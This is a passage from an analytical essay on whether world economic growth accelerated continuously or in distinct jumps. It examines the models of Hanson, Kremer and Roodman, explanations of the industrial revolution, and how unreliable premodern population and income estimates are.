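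One of those two depends on the growth rate of the hunting era, which Hanson estimated from very little data: about 10,000 people two million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BCE, and a few million by 10,000 BCE. The genetic study he relied on found only that it could not rule out exponential growth over this period. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". He still maintained that within a century or so the economy would switch to doubling every month or faster, and that the change would take less than five years.

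Hanson's view is closer to continuous acceleration than it first appears. GWP grew about 480-fold during the hunting mode, and its growth rate then rose about 250-fold, which gives a scale exponent (B) of about 0.9 when averaged over the whole step. The step from farming to industry gives about 0.95, not far below Kremer's estimates. If each new mode grows over a hundred times faster than the last and lasts for a similar number of doublings, all the future modes together take only slightly longer than the next one. So, as Roodman points out, GWP would also reach infinity at a finite date if such jumps continued endlessly. Hanson expected physical limits to stop the process within a few decades of the next transition.

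### What would cause a new mode?

Roodman's main objection is that the sum of exponentials includes no way for the present state of the economy to bring about the next mode. Each term grows at its own rate from the beginning, so the equation, taken literally, implies that the industrial economy already existed two million years ago but was too small to notice. In the plain sum, industry doubles every 15 years and overtakes the other terms in 1903, when GWP was in the trillions of dollars. Projecting it back to 1 CE requires about 127 halvings, which leaves less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a dollar. Industry must therefore have begun later, and the equation can't explain when or why.

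Hanson's answer is that a new mode of growth may require a minimum scale. A factory needs enough customers, and a scientific journal needs enough specialist readers. Alternatively, the number of chances to discover a new mode could be proportional to the size of the economy. Either idea would explain why modes arrive after a certain amount of growth, but neither is in the equations Hanson fitted. Both also make the timing of the jumps depend on scale, as growth does in the theory of continuous acceleration.

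Paul Christiano leans towards continuous acceleration, but in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* he accepts part of the case for distinct jumps. He reasons that people get food by finding it and by producing it. The amount they can find fluctuates but has no strong upward trend, so growth could speed up quite suddenly once farming supplies a large share of the total. He sees no equally good reason for a sudden change at the industrial revolution.

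### The industrial revolution as a one-off transition

Economic historians have proposed many such reasons. Joel Mokyr's explanation centres on useful knowledge. Earlier inventions such as the water mill and the printing press each transformed an industry, but progress then slowed or stopped. In the eighteenth century, practical know-how and scientific understanding began to reinforce each other. Scientific American gives the example of the steam engine, which engineers could improve systematically instead of by trial and error once they understood more of the science. Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for this work. The prize committee, as quoted in INOMICS's *Econ Awards*, said the prerequisites for sustained growth "were not jointly present prior to the Industrial Revolution".

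Robert Allen puts more weight on prices. In his account, expanding trade created a boom in English textiles and made wages unusually high, while England's coal was unusually cheap. Machines that burned coal to save labour were therefore profitable in England but would have lost money elsewhere. They raised productivity and wages, which made it worth inventing more labour-saving machines. *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came* describes Mokyr as explaining the supply of innovation and Allen as explaining the demand for it.

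Neither explanation is settled. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution*, admires Allen's attention to the details of production but is sceptical of his theory. The historians agree more that a transition happened than on what caused it. Ben Garfinkel, who also leans towards a one-off transition, gives some weight to that agreement but notes that the evidence behind their accounts is far from great.

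Garfinkel gives his own arguments in an addendum to the same review. The first is that if more people produce more ideas, China should have led the industrial revolution. Britain instead produced a hugely disproportionate share of the key inventions. China was similarly advanced and had roughly 30 times as many people, but economic historians usually think it made negligible technological progress in the same period.

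Kremer's point that ideas cross borders explains how Britain could use Chinese inventions, but not why so few of the new inventions were Chinese. Britain had a thirtieth of China's population, so to produce more new inventions than China, it needed over 30 times as many per person. World population grew only about 40-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. On these rough figures, the difference in conditions between Britain and China, which Kremer's model leaves out, mattered almost as much for invention as ten thousand years of population growth.

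Christiano doubted that the Chinese case was so damaging. By the figures he used, China's population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800, which looks like accelerating growth. Garfinkel replied that this growth came mostly from American crops and wider trade. Potatoes and maize could grow on land too poor for rice or wheat, so farmers cultivated more of it. By one set of estimates, Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and income per person fell by about a quarter. China had also had earlier surges that did not last. Its population roughly doubled between 1000 and 1200, and by some estimates its iron and steel output in 1000 matched Europe's in 1700.

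Christiano thinks even this is compatible with a Chinese industrial revolution a few centuries later, because random fluctuations lasting 500 years are normal in a model like Roodman's. That is a fair defence of the long-run trend, but a theory that allows for delays of 500 years cannot explain why growth took off around 1800 rather than in 1300 or 2300, which is the question the historians are trying to answer.

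Modern countries provide further evidence that growth depends on more than scale. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, despite their many similarities. Political institutions can evidently hold growth far below what is possible, and growth can surge when that obstacle disappears. Garfinkel suggests that every country faced such obstacles before the industrial revolution, which kept world growth low.

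Energy may have been one of the limits on growth. In an organic economy, nearly all energy comes from plants, which people eat, feed to animals or burn. Wind and water provide some power, but before electricity nobody could store it or move it far from the mill. More energy therefore required more land, which was limited. The shortage of land also held back farming, whereas factories need little land. Coal eased the limit on energy by letting people use what plants had stored over millions of years.

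However, the timing does not fit the idea that coal suddenly released growth. World growth was already rising between 1500 and 1800, and coal made little difference to it before the nineteenth century. British output grew by an average of about 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, doubling about every 115 years, and then by about 2% a year until the early twentieth century. Garfinkel argues that trade and the new crops caused much of the earlier growth and brought Britain to a tipping point. Christiano answered that if those conditions had already greatly accelerated growth, that acceleration is most of what a forecaster wants to explain, whatever happened at the tipping point.

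Christiano also objected to the number of causes. Garfinkel had listed seven differences between premodern and modern economies, including energy, transport, education, finance, attitudes to progress and organised research. If these differences arose at unrelated times over several thousand years, growth would rise in many small steps and look like continuous acceleration. The more differences there are, the more a sudden transition needs an explanation of why they all arose together.

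Garfinkel responded that one can observe that things changed together without knowing why. The changes may also have caused one another. In Allen's account, for example, trade raised wages and encouraged literacy, and both helped make machines worthwhile. Garfinkel conceded that such accounts are never fully satisfying. The reply is reasonable, but the case then depends on whether the changes really were concentrated in a few centuries.

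Garfinkel and Roodman also disagree about what drove growth before 1800. Garfinkel's impression is that most Chinese growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops, reclaimed land and better markets, and little from machines or improved techniques. If so, a theory about invention would describe the wrong process. Roodman replied that "technology" in economic models covers anything that raises output from given inputs, including institutions and customs. More people may mean more societies trying different arrangements and copying the successful ones. Under this broad definition, the Chinese example doesn't contradict the theory, but only if institutions improve by accumulating ideas, which Garfinkel doubts.

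### Models that produce a transition

Economists have built formal models in which growth shifts from slow to fast without any outside event. Many of these models have two sectors. In Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's *Malthus to Solow*, there is a traditional sector that needs land and a modern one that doesn't. Technology improves steadily in both, but no one uses the modern sector until it is productive enough.

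Suppose a worker can produce 100 units on a farm or 50 in a factory, and the factory figure rises by 0.5% a year. For about 140 years, nobody builds a factory, so this progress doesn't show up in the economic record. Once factory work produces more than farming, workers move into factories, and output is no longer tied to a fixed supply of land. The economy changes abruptly even though technology improved steadily. This change happens only once, because the limit set by land can't be removed a second time.

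Oded Galor and David Weil's unified growth theory, from 2000, explains the Malthusian era, the industrial revolution and the demographic transition within a single model. Roodman calls it perhaps the most comprehensive of its kind. It works in stages:

- At first technology improves so slowly that educating children brings little benefit, and the economy remains Malthusian.
- The larger population produces ideas somewhat faster, as in Kremer's model.
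- Once technology is changing quickly enough, education starts to pay, because educated people cope better with new techniques. Parents begin to invest in schooling.
- Educated people also invent more, so technology improves faster still, which raises the return to schooling again.
- Richer parents at first have more children. Later they choose to have fewer and to educate each of them more, and population growth falls.

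In this account, the transition changed how growth works, because the loop between education and technology had not operated before. But population growth started the transition. Continuous acceleration is therefore compatible with a distinct transition, and a finding that growth depended on scale in the farming era would not rule out a change of mechanism in the nineteenth century.

Charles Jones's 2001 paper *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* combined the two views more explicitly. Jones's model starts with the loop between people and ideas and adds institutions such as property rights, which determine what share of output goes to inventors. Jones compared the model with estimates of population and income per person from 25,000 BCE onwards, and Roodman judges that no other model of this type has gone as far in matching historical data. The loop accounts for the long, slow build-up,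 but the rise in inventors' share was the most important single factor in the simulated transition to modern growth.

The model does not explain that rise, and a share of output cannot increase forever. The population loop has no such limit as long as extra output leads to more people. On Jones's account, part of the acceleration since 1800 was a one-off gain, so a forecaster who treats all of it as an effect of scale will overestimate how strongly growth responds to scale.

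## The case that the early record cannot decide: how population figures were made

If growth accelerated continuously with scale, population should have grown faster and faster between the first farms and 1500. If growth came in distinct jumps and farming was a single growth mode, population should have grown at about the same average rate throughout that period. On the third view, nobody can tell which happened, because most population figures for the period are little more than guesses, as are estimates of early output.

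Ben Garfinkel came to this view in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* after looking for evidence that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. He was confident that it rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but found "approximately nothing" to suggest that this continued a much older trend. A one-off transition fitted the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration. If growth did not accelerate continuously, he thought premodern growth most likely followed no simple pattern and stayed below some rough upper limit.

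### Where the figures come from

Researchers can estimate ancient populations from genes, from archaeological remains or by educated guesswork. Newberry's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* compares six long-run datasets and finds that all of them rely broadly on guesswork, because the other two methods cannot yet give world totals over many millennia. At its best, guesswork means adding up regional estimates by specialists. More often, an author slightly adjusts earlier totals, which were themselves slightly adjusted from still earlier ones. Some fairly recent series therefore contain estimates that are 40 to 100 years old.

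Two sets of population estimates matter most for the growth debate. The ecologist Edward Deevey published one in 1960, and it reaches back into the deep past. The other is Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which gives populations country by country from 400 BCE. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers.

Kremer took his figures before 10,000 BCE from Deevey, most of those from then until 1900 from the atlas, and later ones mainly from the United Nations. For 10,000 BCE, the atlas gives 4 million people, while the growth rate that Kremer took from Deevey implies about 5.3 million. He sensibly calculated growth between 25,000 and 10,000 BCE from Deevey alone, which gives 0.0031% a year. Starting with Deevey's figure and ending with the atlas's would have given 0.0012%.

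Other scholars then reused the same numbers. DeLong (1998) combined Kremer's populations with estimates of income to make the output series that Hanson started from. Charles Jones also took his populations from Kremer, according to the data file for Jones (1999), *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* Angus Maddison wrote that he used the atlas "to fill holes" for dates after 1500 and relied on it extensively for earlier ones. In his post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman points to McEvedy and Jones when he explains how ancient populations are known, and his figures for 10,000 BCE and 1 CE match theirs.

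Researchers who study past climate and land use often rely on HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment. Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues describe version 3.2 in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (2017) and say they took most of its pre-1950 population figures from McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci. Livi-Bacci took his early figures from another demographer, Jean-Noël Biraben. The long-run chart in Our World in Data's *Population* (2024) uses a later version of HYDE for all years before 1800.

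So agreement among these series is weak evidence that any of them is right. DeLong plotted eight population series together and warned that their closeness did not show that the estimates were correct, "just that they are the same". Some economists have cited the United States Census Bureau in support of the atlas. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, points out that the Bureau only noted that the atlas's world totals were close to earlier ones. McEvedy and Jones said this closeness was largely deliberate.

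Consensus has misled scholars about more recent centuries too. In *Historical Population Estimates*, Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002) trace the accepted figures for world population since 1650 largely to one man, Walter Willcox, whose work the United Nations endorsed. Willcox particularly wanted to show that European expansion made population grow in the seventeenth century, and Caldwell and Schindlmayr think this probably distorted his results.

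The evidence is thinnest before 400 BCE. As far as Garfinkel could tell, all of Kremer's estimates between 10,000 and 400 BCE go back to a "single speculative paragraph" in a book from decades earlier. Seven of the 38 population figures in Kremer's table fall in that period, and they cover most of the history of farming. Newberry notes that McEvedy and Jones based their estimates for before 10,000 BCE partly on the density of present-day gorilla populations.

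### How McEvedy and Jones filled the gaps

McEvedy and Jones were open about this. "We haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky," they wrote. "Well, not often." They said there were almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, and none for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century. For Burma they cited a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871. They still gave population figures for all three places going back many centuries, and for Burma, to 400 BCE. The ancient historian Bret Devereaux, in *Collections* (2023), calls the atlas "mostly built on sand" and complains that social scientists use it as a foundation anyway.

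Guinnane worked out from the text and the numbers how they arrived at estimates without evidence. He found four methods, which overlap.

One method was to start from the earliest census and work backwards, which can give good results. The historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield began with the English and Welsh census of 1841, subtracted births, added deaths and adjusted for migration to estimate annual populations back to 1541. But they spent years assembling records of births and deaths, and most countries lack such records. McEvedy and Jones often seem to have picked a round amount of growth instead. Their England gains exactly 750,000 people in each half of the seventeenth century, and their Austria gains 250,000 every fifty years from 1650 to 1800.

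McEvedy and Jones also gave the same growth rate to places they thought were alike. Population exactly doubles between 1 and 1000 CE in 35% of the 82 countries with figures for both years, and in 63% the increase is a multiple of 50%. Rounding probably accounts for some of this. They rounded populations below a million to the nearest 100,000, so a country with 100,000 people could only stay the same, double, triple and so on. But rounding can't explain why Afghanistan has exactly half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, or why Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800.

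Where McEvedy and Jones knew something about a country's economy, or thought they did, they estimated how many people it could feed. They defended their figures for medieval Poland by appealing to likely population densities. This is a problem for anyone testing a Malthusian theory, because if they gave more people to economies they considered productive, the data will confirm the theory whether or not it is true. Guinnane told the Long Now Foundation in an interview that a statistical analysis of such data only recovers the compilers' own assumption. Maddison made the problem worse for Africa. He preferred the atlas's figures there because they "assumed a more dynamic growth process", but he offered no independent evidence that African economies had been dynamic.

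The remaining method was to assume that population grew at a steady rate until the late Middle Ages. This assumption matters most for the world total in 1 CE, discussed below.

The atlas's figures for England can be checked against better ones from Wrigley and Schofield. The table shows annual population growth in England and Wales, as Guinnane calculates it from each source.

| Period | McEvedy and Jones | Wrigley and Schofield |
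|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32% | 0.50% |
| 1650–1700 | 0.26% | −0.07% |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10% | 0.26% |

The atlas shows growth slowing gently, but population actually grew quickly, shrank slightly and then grew again. Over the whole 150 years, however, both sources give average growth of about 0.23% a year. This agreement supports Kremer's decision to give long intervals more weight. It is less reassuring about ancient populations, because McEvedy and Jones had a fairly good idea of England's population in 1600 and 1750 but nothing comparable for most of the world in 1 CE.

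### Errors that are not random

Kremer argued that random errors in the data would hide a link between population and growth, not create one. That holds for classical measurement error, which is unrelated to the true value. But Guinnane shows that the atlas's errors tend to be larger for larger populations, because McEvedy and Jones rounded small populations to the nearest 100,000, those between 20 and 100 million to the nearest million, and those above 100 million to the nearest 5 million. Guinnane simulated the rounded-off amounts 1,000 times under each of four assumptions about them. For the year 1500, between 83% and 94% of the simulations showed a detectable correlation between a country's population and its error. With such errors, a researcher can't assume that the true relationship is stronger than the measured one.

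Rounding also distorts growth rates where a country moves from one category to the next. Portugal's population rises from 900,000 in 1400 to 1.25 million in 1500, an increase of 39%. Allowing for rounding, the increase could be from about 20% to about 60%.

Rounding matters much less for world totals. A total of 170 million, correct to the nearest 5 million, is off by at most 1.5%. Rounding does matter at the very start of the series, where Kremer has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 5 million in 5000 BCE. If each figure is accurate only to the nearest million, population might have grown by more than half in those 5,000 years or not at all. In the rest of the series, errors from filling gaps are far larger than errors from rounding. The gap-filling errors depend on what McEvedy and Jones believed about population growth, so they are not random.

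Researchers who compare countries have added errors of their own. The atlas divides Africa into only 12 regions, so economists split each region's total to get figures for some 50 modern African countries. All the countries in a region then have the same growth rate, and Guinnane calls these countries clones. Counting them separately makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Guinnane removed the African clones from a well-known study that found the potato raised population in Europe, Asia and Africa. The estimated effect hardly changed, but its standard error rose by about half and the result was no longer statistically significant.

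Clones also affect Ashraf and Galor's test of the Malthusian link. When Guinnane dropped them, the connection between better technology and denser population remained statistically significant, but its estimated size changed greatly. The direction of the effect therefore seems more reliable than the estimate of its size.

### A figure chosen to fit a curve

The atlas gives a world population of 170 million in 1 CE, which is lower than other sources' estimates. The estimates below, in millions, come from a comparison by the U.S. Census Bureau. The demographer John Durand gave ranges instead of single figures.

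| Source | 1 CE | 1000 | 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones (1978) | 170 | 265 | 425 |
| Biraben (1980) | 255 | 254 | 460 |
| Durand (1974) | 270–330 | 275–345 | 440–540 |
| United Nations (1999) | 300 | 310 | 500 |

The sources' population figures differ by less than a third for 1500 and by much more for 1 CE. An earlier United Nations estimate, from 1973, gives a range of 200 to 400 million for 1 CE. The atlas shows population growing by 56% in the first millennium, while the other three sources show almost no growth.

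McEvedy and Jones preferred their figure for 1 CE because it was 100 million below the accepted figure for 1000 and so, they wrote, "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone agreed on. They used a belief about the shape of population growth to choose a data point, so using that data point to find the shape of population growth is circular. Biraben dismissed the atlas's data for this reason, and Caldwell and Schindlmayr called the reasoning "a dangerous circularity". The blog post *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015) makes the same objection to long-run population series in general, arguing that compilers tend to assume exponential growth and choose numbers accordingly.

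This weakens Kremer's defence that the atlas's compilers had a different theory from his, because they had a smooth curve in mind at least for 1 CE.

The direction of the resulting bias is less obvious. McEvedy and Jones wanted an exponential curve, with its constant growth rate, but their low figure for 1 CE makes growth appear to speed up, because it lowers estimated growth in the ten thousand years before that date and raises it in the centuries after. Their assumption of steady growth within countries has the opposite effect, because it hides any real acceleration along with any real collapse. Nobody can say how these biases balance out in an estimate of the scale exponent (B). But smoothing makes the past look more regular than it was, so any smooth curve, exponential or hyperbolic, will seem to fit better than it should. A model such as Roodman's, which estimates the size of random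 shocks from the same data, will tend to underestimate them.

### How much depends on one number

Kremer lists 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before 1 CE and every 1,135 years afterwards, which looks like clear acceleration. The table changes only the figure for 1 CE.

| People in 1 CE | Source of the figure | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Doubling time, 1 CE to 1500 |
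|---|---|---|---|
| 58 million | HYDE 3.2, lower limit | 2,590 years | 520 years |
| 170 million | McEvedy and Jones | 1,850 years | 1,135 years |
| 232 million | HYDE 3.2, main estimate | 1,710 years | 1,720 years |
| 255 million | Biraben | 1,670 years | 2,035 years |
| 300 million | United Nations (1999) | 1,605 years | 2,985 years |
| 406 million | HYDE 3.2, upper limit | 1,500 years | 22,700 years |

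With Biraben's figure for 1 CE, growth slows down instead of speeding up. Using Biraben's figure for 1500 as well, 460 million, gives a doubling time of about 1,760 years after 1 CE. That is still slower growth than before 1 CE, so the slowdown doesn't come from mixing two sources. The two periods have equal growth rates if the population in 1 CE was about 231 million, which is only 36% more than the atlas's figure and almost exactly HYDE's main estimate.

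The figure for 1 CE has so much influence because it ends one period and starts the next. Raising it by half adds 0.58 doublings to the earlier period's 5.4 and removes 0.58 from the later period's 1.3. An error in the figure for 10,000 BCE matters less. If the true number then was 2 million instead of 4 million, the doubling time before 1 CE would be about 1,560 years, and if it was 8 million, about 2,270 years. In either case, growth would still speed up after 1 CE on the atlas's figures.

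None of this shows that Biraben was right. He wrote that he had no time to go over the existing documentation, and that he collated published figures, drew a curve through them and "extended it into the past". Newberry could not find the source of the United Nations' early figures. But an error of 50% is easy to believe. *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* reports that serious estimates of the Roman empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, and that estimates for the Americas in 1492 differ by a factor of twenty. Some of that disagreement has since narrowed. For North America north of Mexico City, Guinnane cites early twentieth-century estimates of 1.2 to 18 million people and a later range of 1.2 to 6.1 million, which is still a factor of five.

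### HYDE's margins and newer reconstructions

Klein Goldewijk and colleagues are unusual in attaching error margins to their estimates. They put the uncertainty at 95% in 10,000 BCE, 75% in 1 CE, 50% in 850, 25% in 1700, 10% in 1800 and 1% in 2000. For 1 CE this gives the table's range of 58 to 406 million, much wider than the 170 to 330 million they found in the literature. They set the margins partly from published disagreements and partly by judgement, so these are not statistical confidence intervals. They deliberately made the margins wide and consider values outside them very unlikely. The extreme rows of the table are therefore less plausible than the middle ones, but even the narrower range of published estimates is wide enough to turn an acceleration into a slowdown.

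Newberry describes HYDE as "essentially identical" to the atlas apart from better recent data and some local additions, but the world totals differ more than that. For 5000 BCE, HYDE's estimate is 19 million people and Kremer's is 5 million, which changes the pattern of growth in the farming era.

| Period | Doubling time in Kremer's figures | Doubling time in HYDE 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 15,500 years | 2,370 years |
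| 5000 BCE to 1 CE | 980 years | 1,385 years |
| 1 CE to 1700 | 920 years | 1,260 years |

In Kremer's figures, the population growth rate jumps after 5000 BCE and then barely changes for nearly 7,000 years, roughly as Hanson's farming mode would suggest. In HYDE, it rises more gradually, which fits continuous acceleration better. A forecaster could therefore support either view by choosing a dataset, even though the two series share a main source and HYDE's range for 5000 BCE, from 2 to 36 million people, includes Kremer's figure.

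Klein Goldewijk and colleagues advise caution with all figures before 1500 and suspect that their main sources underestimate population. They accept the data for reconstructing land use, partly because the resulting growth rates seem plausible. That standard is reasonable for their purpose but poor for testing growth theories, because such tests are meant to help determine which growth rates are plausible.

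*HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)* (2025) presents a newer version, 3.5, which runs from 10,000 BCE to 2024 and combines updated historical population estimates with land use. It is still a compilation of estimates, and extending it to 2024 does not help establish how many people were alive in 1 CE. Better evidence would have to come from the slow regional work that Guinnane recommends, such as archaeological research on medieval Poland. He thinks economists have discouraged such work by accepting the atlas as good enough.

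### The acceleration that remains

In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Paul Christiano accepted most of this criticism. He agreed that the data for 1 to 1500 CE are very noisy, that a 1.5-fold error in the figure for 1 CE would matter, and that the real error could easily be larger. For example, he calculated that if population had only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, the same growth rate over the previous ten thousand years would have produced a hundredfold increase, which is not far from the usual estimates.

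But in his view this removes only one data point for continuous acceleration. Growth also sped up between the hunting era and the farming era, and again between the farming era and modern times, and he saw no reason to doubt either change. Arithmetic supports him. On Kremer's figures, population doubled about every 207 years between 1500 and 1900. At that rate, it would have doubled 55 times between 10,000 BCE and 1500. But even if only two people had been alive in 10,000 BCE, fewer than 28 doublings would have produced the 425 million of 1500. So no error in the early figures could make average growth before 1500 as fast as growth after it.

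A similar calculation works for the hunting era. If there were two people in 190,000 BCE and 10 million in 10,000 BCE, the highest figure for that date in the Census Bureau's comparison, population would have doubled about once every 8,000 years. From 10 million in 10,000 BCE to 425 million in 1500, it would have doubled about once every 2,100 years. These assumptions exaggerate growth in the hunting era and understate it in the farming era, yet growth still speeds up about fourfold.

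However, the long-run averages fit Hanson's growth modes as well as they fit continuous acceleration. Only the pattern within the farming era could separate the two, and the figures are too poor to show it. Christiano gives that pattern limited weight. He estimates that changes between 10,000 BCE and 1500 make up perhaps a third of the evidence relevant to the choice. He also points out that discarding the early figures removes evidence on both sides. Slow growth between 1 CE and 1500 is one of the main quantitative objections to continuous acceleration, and it depends on the same unreliable numbers. Without them, he falls back on his prior view that gradual acceleration with random shocks is simpler than two sudden jumps.

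Roodman, whose own model uses these data, conceded in the same discussion that they are so bad that elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than informal argument. Garfinkel doubted even the data from after 1500, which Christiano relies on. World population figures are guesses for much of that period, and Garfinkel recalled that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

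Garfinkel also argued that modern data are useful for extending a trend but add little to a test of Kremer's theory. Every theory in the debate accepts that growth rose after the industrial revolution, so the test depends almost entirely on earlier figures.

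## How output per person before 1800 was estimated

Researchers estimate gross world product (GWP) by multiplying each population figure by an estimate of income per person. For most of the world before 1800, that estimate is an assumption.

### Maddison's benchmark years

Angus Maddison estimated world income for only a few benchmark years before the modern era: 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820. He published an influential version in 2001 in the OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy*. On his figures, income per person did not rise in the first millennium, then grew by about 50% between 1000 and 1820.

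Maddison started from a subsistence floor of $400 a year. He filled the gap between that floor and the earliest actual data partly with assumed growth rates. In *The World Economy*, he assumed that income in Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden grew by 0.17% a year from 1500 to 1820. He set income in Canada, Australia and New Zealand at $400 in 1500, 1600 and 1700.

In *A. Maddison*, a review of a later book that revised these estimates, the economic historian Gregory Clark calls the figures before 1820 "fictions". Of the 27 incomes the book lists for 1000 CE, 26 lie between $400 and $450. Clark calculates that $400 a year would buy three quarters of a kilogram of bread a day, or about 1,500 calories, with nothing left for clothes, fuel or shelter. Surviving hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators studied by anthropologists ate a median of 2,340 calories a day, many of them from meat. In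 an economy at the $400 floor, an unskilled worker would earn about 1.55 kg of bread a day. English labourers earned the equivalent of 7 kg a day in 1209 and 9 kg in the 1440s. Clark points out that if Maddison had set subsistence at $700, his figures would show no growth in income from 1 CE to 1820.

Heights estimated from skeletons have not settled how poor people were before 1800. In Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), a reprint with new remarks, DeLong says that men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 160 cm, and takes this as proof of dire poverty. Clark reports a median of 166 cm for societies from 1000 CE or earlier, close to the 168 cm of Englishmen around 1820. Maddison put the average income of those Englishmen at about $1,900.

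The level of the subsistence floor affects estimates of growth less than this dispute suggests. In a Malthusian economy, subsistence is the income at which births balance deaths, which can be above a starvation diet. Slow population growth implies that income stayed near this level but does not show what the level was. If Maddison's floor is too low by the same proportion at every early date, it does not distort growth between those dates. It leads to overstated growth when the starting income is the floor and the later income comes from better evidence, mostly between 1000 and 1820.

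### DeLong's projection back a million years

In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (1998), DeLong inferred early incomes from population growth. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, world population grew faster when income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. DeLong interpreted this as a Malthusian relationship, in which a population's growth rate indicates how far its income is above subsistence. He applied the relationship to Kremer's population figures back to one million BCE. In 2014, he described this approach as making up data where none existed.

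DeLong's calculation starts with an income of about $340 per person for a population that hardly grows, which is his figure for one million BCE before an adjustment described below. It then adds $1,165 for each percentage point of annual population growth. Around 1 CE, the growth rate he used was about 0.055%, which adds $64 and gives $404. Around 1000, the rate was about 0.13%, which adds $154 and gives $494.

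Maddison's later estimates for the same dates move differently. The doubling times below combine each set of incomes with Kremer's populations.

| | DeLong | Maddison |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person, 1 CE | $404 | $467 |
| Income per person, 1000 | $494 | $453 |
| Income per person, 1500 | $512 | $566 |
| Doubling time of GWP, 1 CE to 1000 | 1,075 years | 1,675 years |
| Doubling time of GWP, 1000 to 1500 | 680 years | 500 years |

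In DeLong's figures, income per person rises by 22% in the first millennium and by 4% in the next five centuries. In Maddison's, it falls by 3% and then rises by 25%. With the same population figures, GWP growth therefore speeds up about 1.6-fold between the two periods using DeLong's incomes and about 3.4-fold using Maddison's.

Roodman doubts that DeLong's relation between income and population growth holds for the distant past, because it comes from a period when the world was escaping the Malthusian economy. Industry raised both together in the nineteenth century, which is weak evidence of how they were related in the Bronze Age. Roodman also found that DeLong averaged population growth over three neighbouring intervals without weighting them by length, so the 13 years from 1 to 14 CE count as much as the 186 years from 14 to 200.

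The method also counts population errors twice. If the estimated population growth rate is 0.1 percentage points too high, the income estimate is $117 too high, more than a quarter of DeLong's figure for 1 CE. His income estimates apply a theory to the population record and add no new evidence about the period.

### Roodman's interpolation

Roodman kept Maddison's floor and benchmarks but included later revisions for Western Europe, and his world average for 1500 is $625 instead of Maddison's $566. For dates between benchmarks, he assumed that changes in the logarithm of income per person were proportional to changes in the logarithm of population. Between 1000 and 1500, population rose by 65% and income per person by 38%, so within that period he assumed that income per person rose by about 0.64% for each 1% rise in population.

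This rule gives the wrong result for the Black Death. Population falls from 360 million in 1300 to 350 million in 1400, so income per person falls too, from $551 to $541. Roodman acknowledges that European incomes probably rose. The error is only a few per cent of world output, but it reverses the Malthusian mechanism by making a plague lower GWP proportionally more than population, when it should lower GWP proportionally less. DeLong's method does better, with income per person rising from $331 in 1300 to $476 in 1400, because population grew quickly again in the fifteenth century.

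### The adjustment for new goods

Maddison valued past output at recent prices, which makes no allowance for goods that people could not buy at any price. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 1997 that standard measures therefore greatly understate growth since 1800. DeLong agreed and wrote that he would be extremely unhappy with his current income if he could spend it only on things that existed before 1800.

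DeLong estimated that three quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. In some economic models, real income is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of different goods available. If the old goods are now a quarter of the total, the range has grown fourfold. DeLong therefore multiplied growth in income since 1800 by four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. This adjustment raises the estimated increase in income per person between 1800 and 2000 from about 8.5-fold to about 34-fold.

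DeLong cut every income before 1800 to roughly a quarter of its unadjusted value. The cut raises estimated GWP growth between 1800 and 2000 from 2.0% to 2.7% a year but doesn't change growth between any two earlier dates, so growth between 1000 and 1800 stays at 0.2%. Growth after 1800 is then nearly fourteen times as fast as in the earlier period, compared with about ten times without the adjustment.

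Roodman objected that goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800. He could not measure those gains, so he made no adjustment for any period. If new goods such as printed books, spectacles and mechanical clocks raised real income by only about 70% in total between 1000 and 1800, allowing for them would cancel the extra acceleration that DeLong's adjustment creates.

AI Impacts and Newberry both chose DeLong's series without the adjustment. Newberry thinks DeLong's thought experiment is misleading because someone who grew up around 1800 would not miss later inventions. Hanson's growth modes, however, appear to rest on the adjusted series, because the 37-fold growth he tried to reproduce for the twentieth century matches DeLong's adjusted figures. The unadjusted figures give 19-fold growth. Some of the speed of Hanson's industrial mode therefore comes from the adjustment.

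### What national records show

Since Maddison's book, historians have reconstructed incomes for several countries from documents of the time. Broadberry, in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, describes how he and his colleagues did this for England from 1270. For farming, they multiplied the area under each crop by its yield, which they took from manor accounts, lists of dead farmers' possessions and later farm accounts. For industry, they used sources such as records of cloth exports and a reconstruction of every blast furnace. They added estimates for services, weighted each sector by its share of the economy and divided the total by population. There are similar estimates for Holland from 1510.

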